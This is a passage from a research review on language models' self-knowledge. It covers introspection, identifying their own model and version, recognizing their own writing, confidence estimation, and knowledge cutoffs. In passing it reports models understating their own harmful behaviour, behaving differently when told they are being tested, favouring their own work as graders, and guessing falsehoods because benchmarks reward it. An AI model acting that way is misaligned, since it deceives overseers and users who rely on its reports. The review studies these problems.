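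Binder and colleagues say that a model knows a fact about itself by introspection if it reports the fact correctly and a stronger model, given the same training data and the same question, does not. "I am GPT-4o from OpenAI" is unlikely to qualify, because the developer probably put it in the training data or the prompt. "I am bad at 3-digit multiplication" might qualify, but not if the training data included many corrections of the model's arithmetic, since another model could draw the same conclusion from them.

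This definition is attractive because it addresses the most common suspicion about language models, that they only repeat or recombine what they have read. It also doesn't require a tester to know how the model gets its knowledge. But nobody has run the comparison exactly as defined, with a second model that gets all of the first one's training data. Binder and colleagues instead fine-tuned the second model on examples of the first one's behaviour, and assumed that this was roughly equivalent. Lindsey objects that the definition is too weak, because it allows a model to learn about itself by reading its own output. He prefers to call a model's correct prediction of its own behaviour "self-knowledge" or "self-modeling", and to keep "introspection" for access to current internal states. Lindsey, like Singh and colleagues, also requires the system to represent its state as its own.

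Tests of privileged access have given mixed results. Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, found that models predicted their own answers better than other models did, even without special training. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that a model's explanations of its own behaviour helped others predict that behaviour more than another model's explanations did. But in *Would this change your answer?* (2026), a second model trained on the same data about the target did just as well as the target itself. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that privileged access is possible for certain tasks under favourable conditions, but is neither universal nor reliable.

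### What each purpose requires

For many practical purposes, accuracy is enough. Suppose an editor has time to check five of the ten answers in the table. If she checks the five to which B assigned lower confidence, she will find all four mistakes. Checking five at random would find two on average, and A's forecasts would not help her do better. It makes no difference to her whether B's forecasts came from introspection or from general information that questions about mayors are hard. Likewise, a user who asks whether a chatbot can read a scanned document only needs a correct answer. Control predictors are still useful, because a simple classifier that does as well as the system may be cheaper to use. The editor should also test the forecasts on the kind of questions she will ask, because B's would not help with a list that contained only questions about mayors.

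A self-report needs privileged access when it is meant to reveal something that outside evaluation can't. A developer might want to ask a new model whether it has a goal it has never acted on, or how it would behave in a situation that nobody can safely stage. An answer that would fit any AI assistant is poor evidence about this one. Blandfort and Pawar found that models also understated their own harmful behaviour compared with what they said about AI agents in general. Questions about whether a model has feelings are even harder, because its training data is full of people describing their feelings and nobody has an independent measurement to check its answer against.

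In such cases the tester can't score the report, so she needs some other reason to think that it depends on the state it describes. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, looked for one inside the network. They fine-tuned models to make choices for fictional characters with hidden preferences, then asked the models to state those preferences. All the models chose well, but only some stated the preferences accurately. The researchers then compared the trained parts of the network that mattered for choosing with those that mattered for reporting. The similarity averaged 0.34 in the accurate models and 0.08 in the inaccurate ones, where 1 is a perfect match. They could confirm that the measure worked only because they could check the stated preferences against the models' choices. Before anyone relies on it to test reports of a hidden goal, researchers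 would have to show that it also works for states unlike these preferences.

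## Knowing which system it is

Identity is the easiest kind of self-knowledge to score, because the developer already knows the right answers. The strongest models of late 2026 get many questions about their identity wrong unless someone tells them which system they are.

### What there is to know

Claude Haiku 5.5 is a language model in Anthropic's Claude family. Haiku is its *tier*, Anthropic's name for the smaller models in the family (Sonnet and Opus are larger), and 5.5 is its version. A fuller self-model would also include roughly how capable it is compared with other models, and whether Anthropic is training it, someone is testing it, or a customer is using it. Researchers often call all of this *situational awareness*. In their scheme, Li and colleagues use the term more narrowly, applying it mainly to a system's surroundings.

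A model's circumstances can change while its weights stay the same. It can run in a test in the morning and serve customers in the afternoon, so no single description of those circumstances learned in training could be right about both.

The word "it" is also ambiguous. *The Artificial Self* points out that a model can identify with its weights, with a persona, or with a whole model family. "I am Claude" fully answers a question about the family, but not one about these particular weights. Testers therefore have to specify which they mean, and score family, tier and version separately.

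### Why training doesn't settle it

*Exploring Claude/GPT Knowledge Cutoffs & Pre-training Timelines* (Shankar, 2026) divides the training of a large model into three stages. The network first learns to continue an enormous amount of general text, then is trained on better and more specialized material, and finally learns to act as an assistant.

Nearly all the text used in the first stage of training is older than the model. Nobody had yet written about Haiku 5.5 when its training pages were written, but many people had written about earlier models and posted conversations with them. Even if a page described Haiku 5.5, nothing on it would show that the model learning from it was Haiku 5.5. The network could learn that Haiku 5.5 is fast, as it learns that a certain car is fast, without learning that it is Haiku 5.5. The developer can teach it this in the last stage of training or state it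 in the prompt later.

Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI tools, called it "infuriating", though unsurprising given the age of their training data, that these products answer questions about themselves so badly. He praised one exception, Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, whose instructions tell the model to look up the documentation whenever a user asks what the tool can do.

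### Asking without giving the answer away

Most chat products begin each conversation with a *system prompt*, a set of instructions that the user doesn't normally see. If the prompt contains the model's name, a correct answer to "Which model are you?" shows only that the model can read the prompt. A tester can sometimes check whether the name is there. Willison notes that Anthropic publishes the system prompts of its chat products, in an archive going back to July 2024, and that no other major laboratory does this.

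The usual solution is to query the model through a developer interface without a system prompt, but the companies that host models may add a hidden one. *Who do LLMs self-identify as*, a survey from mid-2026, checked for this by sending very short messages such as "hi" and looking at how many tokens (fragments of text) the host counted. A count above ten meant the host had probably added something. Of 238 models, 180 had at least one host that passed, and the survey ran ten more itself.

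It then asked each model eight short questions, such as "Who are you?", five times in each of eight languages, for a total of 320 answers per model. A separate set of questions took the form "Are you Qwen?", and some of these used invented names, such as Solace and Cobalt, to test how readily a model says yes regardless of the name.

The format of the conversation also affects how a model describes itself. In *As a Language Model*, Maczan (2026) tested eight small open models with and without the chat template, the markers that separate the user's turns from the assistant's. With the template, the models produced more disclaimers like "I'm just an AI" and fewer phrases like "I feel". A tester comparing two models has to use the same format for both, because otherwise any difference between them may come from the markers.

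### The family, but not the version

About 60 per cent of the 190 models in the survey gave a name from the wrong family at least once, but the median model did so in under 1 per cent of its answers. The overall rate was about 8 per cent. Some of the mistakes were very consistent. When versions of Kimi, a Chinese model, gave a wrong name, it was "Claude" roughly 95 to 100 per cent of the time. A common explanation is that the developer trained the model on another company's outputs. That explanation fits Kimi well but is less natural for a Claude model that called itself Qwen when answering in Chinese.

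The survey scored only the family, which a model can get right without knowing exactly which model it is. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) had already shown this with four reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. They gave the right family in 314 of 320 trials, but none gave its actual model name.

Variengien (2026), in *LLMs don't know who they are*, found the same gap in much newer models. He asked the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI, running without a system prompt, to guess their identity. Each could name several candidates and give each one a probability. The models identified with their family, such as ChatGPT or Claude, but could not tell which tier they were, such as Haiku, Sonnet or Opus, or which version, such as Opus 5 or Opus 5.5.

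Variengien also asked the models to estimate their general capability on Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Recent models guessed too low. Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest public model, and the much smaller Haiku 5.5 gave similar estimates, so these would not help anyone choose between them.

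He then gave the models free access to the web and let them write code to test their own abilities. Their answers barely changed. Most of the changes came when a model found its training cutoff, the date at which its training text ends, and inferred that it must be a model released after that date. This is sensible, but an outsider who knew the date could make the same inference. It also doesn't help identify the tier if a company released several at about the same time.

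Variengien suggests that models seem not to retain their training as knowledge about themselves. They solve very hard problems in millions of practice episodes, yet their self-models may come more from descriptions of earlier leading models in the training text. This would explain the low estimates, since those models were weaker. But developers may also have trained the models to sound modest, which the disclaimers that Maczan studied make plausible. One could test between these explanations by asking the same model to estimate the score of a typical leading model released after its own training cutoff. If it gives that model a much higher score than itself, modesty is the better explanation.

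These results all come from one blog post, which Variengien labels "quick experimental results". It was published on 5 December 2026, so nobody has had time to repeat the experiments, and it covers only two companies. The self-testing part shows what the models did without step-by-step instructions for measuring their abilities, and they might do better with them.

Models fail at this even though their own output contains evidence of which model wrote it. *Forty Questions* (2026) identified which of 94 models had written a set of forty one-word answers, to prompts like "Name a color", 92.5 per cent of the time. *One Sequence Is Enough* (2026) used a classifier on sequences of whole numbers and correctly attributed 701 of 756 answers from 51 models. But both methods compare new answers with stored answers from every candidate, which a model that has only its own answers can't do.

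Closely related models are hard to tell apart even with the collection. The classifier in *One Sequence Is Enough* mistook Gemini 3.7 Flash for Gemini 3.8 Flash in 57 per cent of single answers, and GPT-6.1 Sol for GPT-6 Astra in 42 per cent. When it used five answers at a time, the Gemini figure rose to 78 per cent. If a model can't tell its own version from the next one by its behaviour, the task may be impossible for anyone who has only a few answers.

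### Recognizing its own writing

Another way to test identity is to show a model some text and ask whether the model wrote it. Unless someone has stored the earlier conversation, the model has no record of it and has to judge from the text. This matters in practice because developers use models to grade and monitor other models, and a grader that recognizes its own work may favour it.

Results published by several groups in 2024 disagreed on whether language models can recognize their own writing. As Lindsey summarizes them, Panickssery and colleagues found that models have some ability to tell their own text from that of people and other models, and that the models better at this also had a stronger preference for their own answers. Davidson and colleagues found no consistent recognition, because models chose whichever answer they thought best. The same year, Laine and colleagues included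 recognition tasks in the Situational Awareness Dataset, which measures what models know about their own nature and circumstances. *From Implicit to Explicit* (2025) describes these tasks as harder than the earlier summary-writing tests, since models had to continue a text and then recognize the result. Some models scored clearly above chance and others did not.

Much of the positive evidence came from tests that compare a model's text with a human's, as AwarenessBench also does. A model can pass such a test by distinguishing machine writing from human writing, without identifying which machine wrote the text.

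A model can also use length to recognize its own text. Ackerman and Panickssery (2024), in *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct*, found that the chat version of Llama 3 8B correctly took longer texts to be its own. The base model wrongly took shorter texts to be its own and could hardly tell its writing from a human's. They concluded that a model must have seen its own writing in training before it can recognize it.

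The task is much harder with many candidates. Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025, *Know Thyself?*) asked models which of ten models had written a text, and the models did little better than guessing. They gave 97.7 per cent of all attributions to the GPT and Claude families, which had written only 40 per cent of the texts. The models apparently named the most famous candidates.

St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, set out to explain the disagreement. They had 21 models answer 250 prompts covering summaries, conversation, safety questions and programming. Each model then judged either a pair of texts ("Which response is your original output?") or a single text. The texts appeared either in the user's message or as the assistant's own earlier turns. Accuracy varied widely with these choices and was generally higher for pairs and for texts in the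 user's message.

The main confound was quality. A model that cannot tell which text it wrote, but always claims the better one, will score nearly 100 per cent against a much weaker writer and nearly 0 against a much stronger one. St. Amand and colleagues found a milder form of this pattern, using ratings based on people's votes between pairs of answers. When the pairs appeared in the user's message, accuracy rose by about 15 percentage points for every 100 points the judge was rated above the other writer. Some judges scored below chance against stronger writers.

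Quality doesn't fully explain the judges' success. In the same format, the researchers estimated how each judge would do against a writer with an equal rating, and 21 of 23 estimates were above chance, 17 of them clearly. With a single text placed in the assistant's turn, every estimate was within 5 percentage points of chance. The researchers did not control for the length or correctness of the answers, which may account for some of the remaining success.

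Another experiment by St. Amand and colleagues casts doubt on whether such a judgement has much to do with a self. They fine-tuned GPT-OSS 20B to identify texts by another model, Qwen, as its own. The model learned to label Qwen's style as its own and also came to prefer it, ranking Qwen's answers an average of 1.14 places higher than before among answers from many models.

### Familiar text

A model might also claim whatever is familiar, meaning text that it would have found easy to predict. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, measured the effect of familiar text without asking the models anything. They used *entropy*, which is low when a model puts nearly all its probability on one next token and high when it spreads it over many:

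H = −Σ p log p

Five chat models read answers to the same 20 prompts, and each model's next-token probabilities had the lowest average entropy on its own answers. The base version of Llama 3.1 70B showed no such difference. The chat models therefore respond differently to their own text, though this alone doesn't mean they can report doing so.

However, how familiar a text is to a model is an unreliable guide to whether the model wrote it. *LLM Self-Recognition* (2026) tried to separate models' news summaries from human ones by how predictable they were to each model. For Llama models that saw the summary without the prompt, this method did not consistently beat chance. For one Mistral model, the human summaries were mostly more predictable than its own.

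G. and Lindsey also tested explicit reports, which worked differently. They asked Llama 3.1 70B to think of a food and explain why it was interesting, but started its answer with "Haggis is". The model detected this when asked whether someone had written the beginning. They then replaced its stored representation of the question with the one for "Describe haggis", without changing the answer, so that the text matched what the question called for. Across five topics, the probability that the model reported interference had been between 0.56 and 0.99. After the replacement, it fell to below 0.01 in four topics and to 0.16 in the fifth. The effect did not pass through the model's representation of how surprising the text was, so the report seems to come from comparing a plan with the text.

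### What a prompt can supply

A developer can write the maker, name, tier and version into the system prompt, which solves the problem for most users. The prompt can also include a measured capability score, although a general score doesn't show which particular tasks the model will fail. The model would be right only because the prompt is right, and like EPILOG with its sentence about transportation problems, it may have no way to notice a mistake. The wording also matters, since *The Artificial Self* reports that telling a model to identify with, for example, its weights or a persona can change its behaviour as much as giving it different goals.

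The prompt can also state the circumstances, but testers often have reason to leave them out. They usually want to know how the model behaves in ordinary use, and a model that reads "this is a test" may behave differently. If the model isn't told its circumstances, or has reason to doubt what it reads, it has to work them out from clues in the conversation.

Authorship is the hardest of these facts to supply. The chat format labels some turns as the assistant's, but anyone who controls the format can put other words in those turns, as G. and Lindsey did with the haggis. A document that a user pastes in has no label. An agent on a long project reads its own notes mixed with web pages, files and the output of other programs. G. and Lindsey did not test whether models can still pick out their own text in such a mixture.

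## Knowing what it does not know

A developer can put a model's name in its prompt, but nobody can list everything the model doesn't know. The model, or someone testing it, has to estimate for each question whether the model knows the answer. The estimate is usually a *confidence*, the probability that the model's answer is right.

### Asking, sampling and training

A user who asks a chatbot when a small Danish town got its railway station can also ask how likely its answer is to be right. This is the easiest way to get a confidence estimate, since it adds only a few words of output and works even if the developer keeps the weights secret. But the estimate may have little to do with whether the model is right. *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer, 2026) asked ten small open models how likely they were to answer each of a large set of questions correctly.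 On average, the forecasts had a correlation of only 0.04 with the models' accuracy. The prompts left out the chat format that most of these models were trained on, which may have made the forecasts worse.

A user who doesn't ask a model how confident it is has to rely on hedges such as "I think", which models rarely volunteer. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), models hedged in 24.7 per cent of their wrong answers and 11.1 per cent of their right ones. Hedging distinguished wrong answers from right ones only slightly better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.56 (chance is 0.5).

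Stated confidence can also depend on irrelevant cues. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) describes an experiment in which people felt surer of remembering words they had seen in large print. It warns that the wording of a prompt or a quirk of the benchmark may likewise make a language model's self-assessment seem to improve. The survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026) leaves open whether models assess their own thinking or only reproduce memorized patterns.

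Another way is to ask the question several times, at a temperature that allows some variation, and measure how often the answers agree. If nine out of ten answers are 1874, the chatbot probably has some information about the station, but if it gives ten different years, it is probably guessing. Ten answers take about ten times as much computation as one, and the tester has to decide which of them count as the same, since "Washington" and "George Washington" are different strings. Agreement is also a poor guide when a question has many right answers, such as "Name a European capital". The method fails most seriously when the model makes the same mistake every time, because its answers then agree perfectly.

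The third way is to train a predictor. The tester collects questions with known answers, records which ones the model gets right, and trains a second program, or a modified copy of the model, to predict from the model's outputs or activations whether its answer is right. Each estimate then takes little computation, but the training needs thousands of questions with known answers, and only someone with the model's weights can get its activations. The predictor may also fail on questions unlike those it was trained on.

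### P(True) and P(IK)

Yax and colleagues took much of their method from *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022). Kadavath and colleagues, working at Anthropic, studied two probabilities using models of up to 52 billion weights.

*P(True)* is the probability the model assigns to a particular answer being true. Testers show the model a question and the answer it gave, ask whether the answer is (A) true or (B) false, and record the probability it assigns to (A). When the prompt contained no worked examples or other attempts, this probability was usually close to 50 per cent and poorly calibrated. The method worked best when the prompt contained twenty worked examples and the model saw five of its own attempts at the question before judging one of them. Seeing the other attempts helped less with long answers such as computer programs. For the largest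 models, answers with a P(True) above 50 per cent were far more likely to be right than answers in general.

A model could judge anyone's answer in this way, so P(True) is mainly about the world. *P(IK)*, where IK stands for "I know", is the probability that the model itself will answer a question correctly, estimated before there is any answer to judge. To train the model to predict it, Kadavath and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each question at a temperature of 1. If 20 were right and 10 wrong, they put 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know" into the training data, so that the best prediction was two-thirds. They gave the model an extra output for this number and trained it on trivia questions.

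To see what carried over, they tested the predictor on other tasks, and compared it with one trained on trivia, arithmetic, missing words and Python functions together. Neither had trained on the word problems:

| Task | Trained on trivia: AUROC | Brier score | Trained on four tasks: AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.151 | 0.873 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.194 | 0.987 | 0.042 |
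| Filling in a missing word | 0.606 | 0.431 | 0.853 | 0.108 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.687 | 0.164 | 0.881 | 0.109 |
| Mathematical word problems | 0.624 | 0.200 | 0.752 | 0.121 |

The trivia predictor could still tell which questions the model would get right, very well in arithmetic and weakly elsewhere. Its calibration declined more, mostly because it was underconfident. On the missing-word task it gave every question a low probability, and its Brier score of 0.431 is much worse than the 0.25 for a constant forecast of 50 per cent. The Brier scores for word problems overstate the predictor's skill, because the model failed most of these problems and a forecast of failure was usually right.

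P(IK) also responded to information in the prompt, although the training questions included none. It was 18 per cent when the researchers asked which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, and rose to 78 per cent when they added an encyclopedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame. For word problems, helpful hints raised P(IK), hints from a different problem lowered it, and misleading hints partly fooled the model.

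A predictor like this might learn only which questions are hard for everyone. Kadavath and colleagues therefore trained predictors for two models, A and B, with the same design but different training text. Each model was slightly more confident on trivia questions that only it got right. A's average P(IK) was 0.463 on the questions only A got right and 0.408 on those only B got right, while B's averages were 0.409 and 0.477. In a second experiment, they used each model as the starting point for predicting the other's successes. B predicted A's successes as well as A did (both had an AUROC of 0.863), but A was worse than B at predicting B's (0.846 against 0.872). The predictors probably learned mostly how hard questions are in general, and a little that was specific to the model. Ashuach and colleagues later found a similarly small advantage in models' activations.

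These were base models. Kadavath and colleagues also tested versions trained further on human ratings and found their probabilities badly calibrated, though raising the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed this on three tests.

### The two signals in trained confidence

Yax and colleagues wanted to know what such a predictor learns. They used multiple-choice questions about science, medicine and arithmetic, which the models had to answer without writing out any reasoning. This let them read the probability of every option directly, with no need to sample. A model's *accuracy* on a question is the probability it gives to the correct option. Its *consistency* measures how far it concentrates its probability on one option, whether or not that option is correct:

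Consistency = 1 − H / log M

Here M is the number of options and H is the entropy of the model's probabilities over them. Consistency is 0 if the model spreads its probability evenly and 1 if it puts all of it on one option. The two quantities come apart when a model is confidently wrong, as in these invented cases with four options:

| | Correct option | Wrong options | Accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
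| Confidently right | 0.97 | 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| Guessing | 0.25 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Confidently wrong | 0.01 | 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.88 |

The researchers fine-tuned a copy of each of the ten models to predict the model's accuracy before it answered. The prediction came from a *probe*, a simple formula that turns the network's final activations into one number. They tested each copy on topics left out of its training, such as ophthalmology for a copy trained on surgery and pharmacology. The training left each copy unable to answer questions, so a chatbot that used this method would need to run the original as well.

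On the held-out topics, the correlation between confidence and accuracy averaged 0.73, up from 0.04 before training. This comparison slightly overstates the effect of training, because the earlier figure came from asking the models in words and the later one from a probe, but the improvement appeared in every model and on every set of questions.

The researchers had trained the copies to predict accuracy, but on science and medicine questions most copies' confidence tracked consistency more closely. For one model, Qwen3.5-9B, confidence on medical questions had a correlation of 0.81 with accuracy and 0.94 with consistency. Confidence was high when the model reliably chose the same option, whether right or wrong. It never fell below 25 per cent, the accuracy of a blind guess, though the model did worse than that on many questions. In arithmetic, confidence correlated more strongly with accuracy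 (0.99) than with consistency (0.84).

Yax and colleagues attribute the difference to how closely the test resembled the training. The held-out arithmetic was easy multiplication, and the copies had trained on easy addition and harder multiplication. Ophthalmology has much less in common with surgery. To check this explanation, the researchers gave science and medical questions to the copies trained on arithmetic, and the copies' confidence now followed consistency instead. For copies trained on science or medicine, confidence followed consistency on every set of questions. Across more than 38,000 test questions, confidence moved away from accuracy and towards consistency as the questions became less like those in training.

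The copies also learned to track consistency early in training, and learned only later how accurate they were on particular training questions. In science and medicine, that later knowledge did not carry over to new topics.

The probe sat at the end of the network, where the option probabilities are almost complete, so it could simply have read consistency off them. Moving it to the middle lowered the average correlation between confidence and accuracy to 0.55, but confidence still followed consistency. The main loss was in arithmetic, where confidence no longer tracked accuracy. Information about how settled the answer will be is therefore available well before the output.

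Yax and colleagues call consistency tracking a form of first-person metacognition because it reads a property of the model's own state. They compare accuracy tracking to the knowledge of an outside observer who has seen how the model performs on certain topics. This interpretation is reasonable, but they did not test whether a different model could predict consistency equally well. Since many of the same questions are hard for different models, consistency tracking may rely less on first-person access than it appears to.

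The experiment shows why a model can fail to detect its confident mistakes. Training text contains errors, and a model can learn a false date as firmly as a true one. Both then produce the same concentrated probabilities, so the probabilities can't reveal which date is false. Repeated sampling fails for the same reason, and asking the model to check its answer is unlikely to help if the check relies on the same false belief. Someone has to bring in other evidence, such as a reference book or the model's record on very similar questions. Reasoning might also expose some errors, such as a graduation date earlier than the person's birth. Yax and colleagues tested only small models that answered immediately, so they could not see how often reasoning exposes such errors.

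### Known and unknown names

A model can sometimes detect that it lacks an answer before it tries to produce one. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces how this works in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. A group of connected features, or patterns of activation, leads to the reply "I don't know" and is active by default. When a question is about someone or something familiar, features for known entities suppress this group and the model answers. Otherwise the group stays active and the model declines.

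The mechanism can misfire when a name is familiar but the fact is missing. Suppose a user asks for the title of a researcher's first paper. The researcher's name appeared often in the model's training data, so the known-entity features suppress "I don't know", but the model never learned the title. It instead writes the most probable continuation, which is a plausible title that doesn't exist. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that such misfires cause many *hallucinations*, which are plausible falsehoods that a model presents as fact.

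*Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) found directions in models' activations that distinguish known from unknown entities, such as athletes and films. Pushing the activations along these directions made a chat model refuse questions about entities it knew, or invent facts about unknown ones that it would otherwise have declined to discuss. The directions therefore help cause the refusals. The researchers found them with a tool trained on the base model, which suggests that chat training uses a distinction the network had already learned.

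This kind of self-knowledge is real but coarse, because the mechanism responds mainly to whether the name is familiar, whereas Schubert's ASK routine searches for the particular statement in question.

### Why guessing pays

A wrong answer doesn't prove that a model failed to register its own ignorance, because the model may have had an incentive to guess. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

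Most benchmarks award one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model's best guess has a probability p of being right, the expected scores are:

Guess: p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

"I don't know": 0

If a right answer scores one point and a wrong answer or no answer scores zero, guessing is better than not answering whenever the chance of being right, p, is above zero. This is true even for a birthday picked at random, where p is 1/365. If a wrong answer instead loses k points, the expected score for guessing becomes p − k(1 − p), which is positive only when p is greater than k / (1 + k). A model should therefore answer only if it is more than 50 per cent sure when the penalty is one point, or more than 75 per cent sure when the penalty is three points.

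Kalai and colleagues compare a model A, which always admits uncertainty, with an otherwise similar model B, which always guesses. Suppose there are 100 questions, both models know 70 of the answers, and B guesses 6 of the other 30 correctly:

| | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Score without a penalty | Score with one point off per wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 0 | 30 | 70 | 70 |
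| B | 76 | 24 | 0 | 76 | 52 |

B wins under the usual scoring even though it told the user 24 falsehoods. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists several of the best-known benchmarks that give no credit for expressing uncertainty, including MMLU-Pro, GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam. It adds that human raters often prefer confident answers, so training on their ratings also discourages models from expressing uncertainty.

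The scoring explains why guessing survives later training. Kalai and colleagues argue that the errors begin earlier, because a model that learns to imitate text will get some facts wrong even if the text contains no mistakes. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work one out from others. Kalai and colleagues expect that if 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a base model will invent at least 20 per cent of birthdays. They don't think a few more hallucination tests would help much while the main benchmarks reward guessing, so they want to change how those benchmarks are scored.

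The arithmetic shows that there is an incentive to guess, but not how much of the guessing results from it. Someone testing self-knowledge should tell the model the penalty for a wrong answer, or ask for an answer and a confidence level separately.

### Knowing where its knowledge ends

A model's knowledge of recent events stops around its training cutoff, so it should be able to report which period its knowledge covers. This matters to people who test financial forecasts on past data. Asking a model to predict a share price from 2021 is a worthless test if the model has memorized the price.

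*LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces FinDendro, a benchmark built from 2,226 dated facts about the United States between 1999 and 2026, such as monthly inflation, share prices and interest-rate decisions. One question asks the model to pick the right value, usually from four. A separate question offers each value twice, once with "I know this value" and once with "I do not know this value" and a best guess. To measure knowledge, the researchers used only the 1,340 facts that a model could not get right by repeating the previous month's figure. Random guessing would get about 27 per cent of those 1,340 right.

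GPT-5, OpenAI's main model of 2025, got 76 per cent of these facts right but claimed to know only 38 per cent of them. Its claims were still informative, since it was right on 95 per cent of the facts it claimed to know and 61 per cent of those it said it didn't know. Two small Qwen models instead claimed to know about 70 per cent of the facts but got only 36 and 37 per cent right.

For each model, Qian and colleagues also estimated the last quarter whose facts it knew and the last quarter whose facts it claimed to know. For GPT-5 both were the third quarter of 2024, which matches OpenAI's stated cutoff. Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy fell to chance for facts after the second quarter of 2021, but it claimed to know facts up to the first quarter of 2023, seven quarters later. The size of such gaps can depend on the threshold the researchers choose. With a lower threshold, Llama's gap hardly changed,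 but GPT-4o's grew from one quarter to six.

Llama's claims ended closer to its official cutoff, December 2023, than to the point where its knowledge ran out. A model can learn an official date from text, and Llama's chat template prints it in the prompt. *The Date You Didn't Set* (2026) reports that Llama models lost accuracy when the prompt gave an old date, such as 1963, as the current one, largely because they refused to answer or questioned the date. When the researchers changed the printed cutoff to 1900, so that 1963 came after it, the loss on a general-knowledge test disappeared. At least part of the models' behaviour therefore depended on the printed cutoff.

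Telling a model to answer as if the date were earlier changes what it claims to know far more than what it knows. GPT-5 claimed to already know the outcome 39 per cent of the time without this instruction and 1 per cent with it, while its accuracy fell only from 76 to 75 per cent. When asked to "predict" Intel's share price for the end of January 2021, it denied knowing the outcome but chose the exact figure, $55.51.

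GPT-5 may not misjudge itself as badly as the totals suggest. The gap was widest for share prices, where it chose the right price 59 per cent of the time but claimed to know it only 5 per cent. Picking a price from a list of four is easier than recalling it to the cent, and someone who is 60 per cent sure might reasonably say "I don't know". Asking the model for its confidence as a percentage would distinguish poor self-knowledge from a strict standard for what counts as knowing. In either case, a forecasting test is invalid if the model remembers the price.

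### How often the newest models admit ignorance

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark of hard factual questions. The score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Declining to answer does not change the score, so guessing raises the expected score only when a model is more than 50 per cent confident. Artificial Analysis (2025), the testing company behind the benchmark, reported that the leading models of November 2025 scored only slightly above zero. By April 2026 the best score was 33, according to Artificial Analysis. As of December 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* lists Claude Fable 5.2 first with 67, even though this version drops questions that had become too easy and most models score lower on it.

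Much of this progress comes from greater knowledge. Fable 5.2 answers 79 per cent of the questions correctly, and its net score of 67 implies that it gets about 12 per cent wrong. It declines or only partly answers the other 9 per cent or so. So when it doesn't give the right answer, it gives a wrong one more than half the time.

Artificial Analysis calls this share the *hallucination rate*: wrong answers divided by all answers that are wrong, partial or missing. It varies widely between leading models. Two versions of Google's Gemini 4 have the lowest rate, 4 per cent. On the earlier version of the benchmark, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured 92 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 51 per cent for its successor, GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy. By contrast, Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 declines less often than Mythos 5 and gives more right and more wrong answers, and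 that its net score is slightly lower.

A low hallucination rate doesn't by itself show that a model knows what it doesn't know, because a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero. Similarly, always saying "no" earns credit on the knowledge boundary test in AwarenessBench. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate, at 8 per cent. To find out whether Gemini 4 declines the right questions, a tester would have to make it answer the ones it declined and compare its accuracy on those with its accuracy on the rest.

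## Predicting its own success at tasks

A model finishes a factual question by answering it, but repairing a program can take fifty steps. A model that knows exactly which line is wrong can still fail because it has no permission to edit the file, runs out of time, or breaks something else. To predict whether it will succeed, it needs information about its tools and limits, and about how reliably it will carry out later steps. The right prediction can also change while the model stays the same, for instance when a developer gives it a web browser.

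### A robot that learns its own body

The clearest example of a working ability model comes from robotics. As *Body models in humans, animals, and robots* (2020) points out, manufacturers traditionally ship an industrial arm with a fixed model of its body, which becomes wrong if the arm bends. In 2006 Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson described a robot that learned a model of its own body and used it to plan after damage. A robot can learn such a model by moving, recording its sensor readings, and searching for the body structure that would produce the same readings in a simulator.

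The robot in *Full-Body Visual Self-Modeling of Robot Morphologies* (2021) detects damage by comparing the shape its self-model predicts with the shape it observes. If the error is much larger than it was when the body was intact, the robot works backwards through the self-model to find what kind of damage would explain the new shape. It then collects a small amount of new data and updates the model.

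In *Egocentric Visual Self-Modeling for Autonomous Robot Dynamics Prediction and Adaptation* (2022), researchers replaced a legged robot's right hind leg with a damaged one. The robot retrained its self-model until the predicted movements matched those it measured by sight, and used the new model to walk forward. The robot in *Teaching Robots to Build Simulations of Themselves* (2023) learns its self-model from two-dimensional video and can plan movements without hand-written equations for its joints.

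A robot with such a model can calculate that a shelf is out of reach without having that fact stored in advance. But it predicts only its own movements, and it can measure the result of each one immediately. A language model has to predict the outcome of a long chain of different actions. It often gets no feedback on whether a program it wrote worked, and even when it does, the feedback usually doesn't change its weights.

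### Forecasts on 1,140 coding tasks

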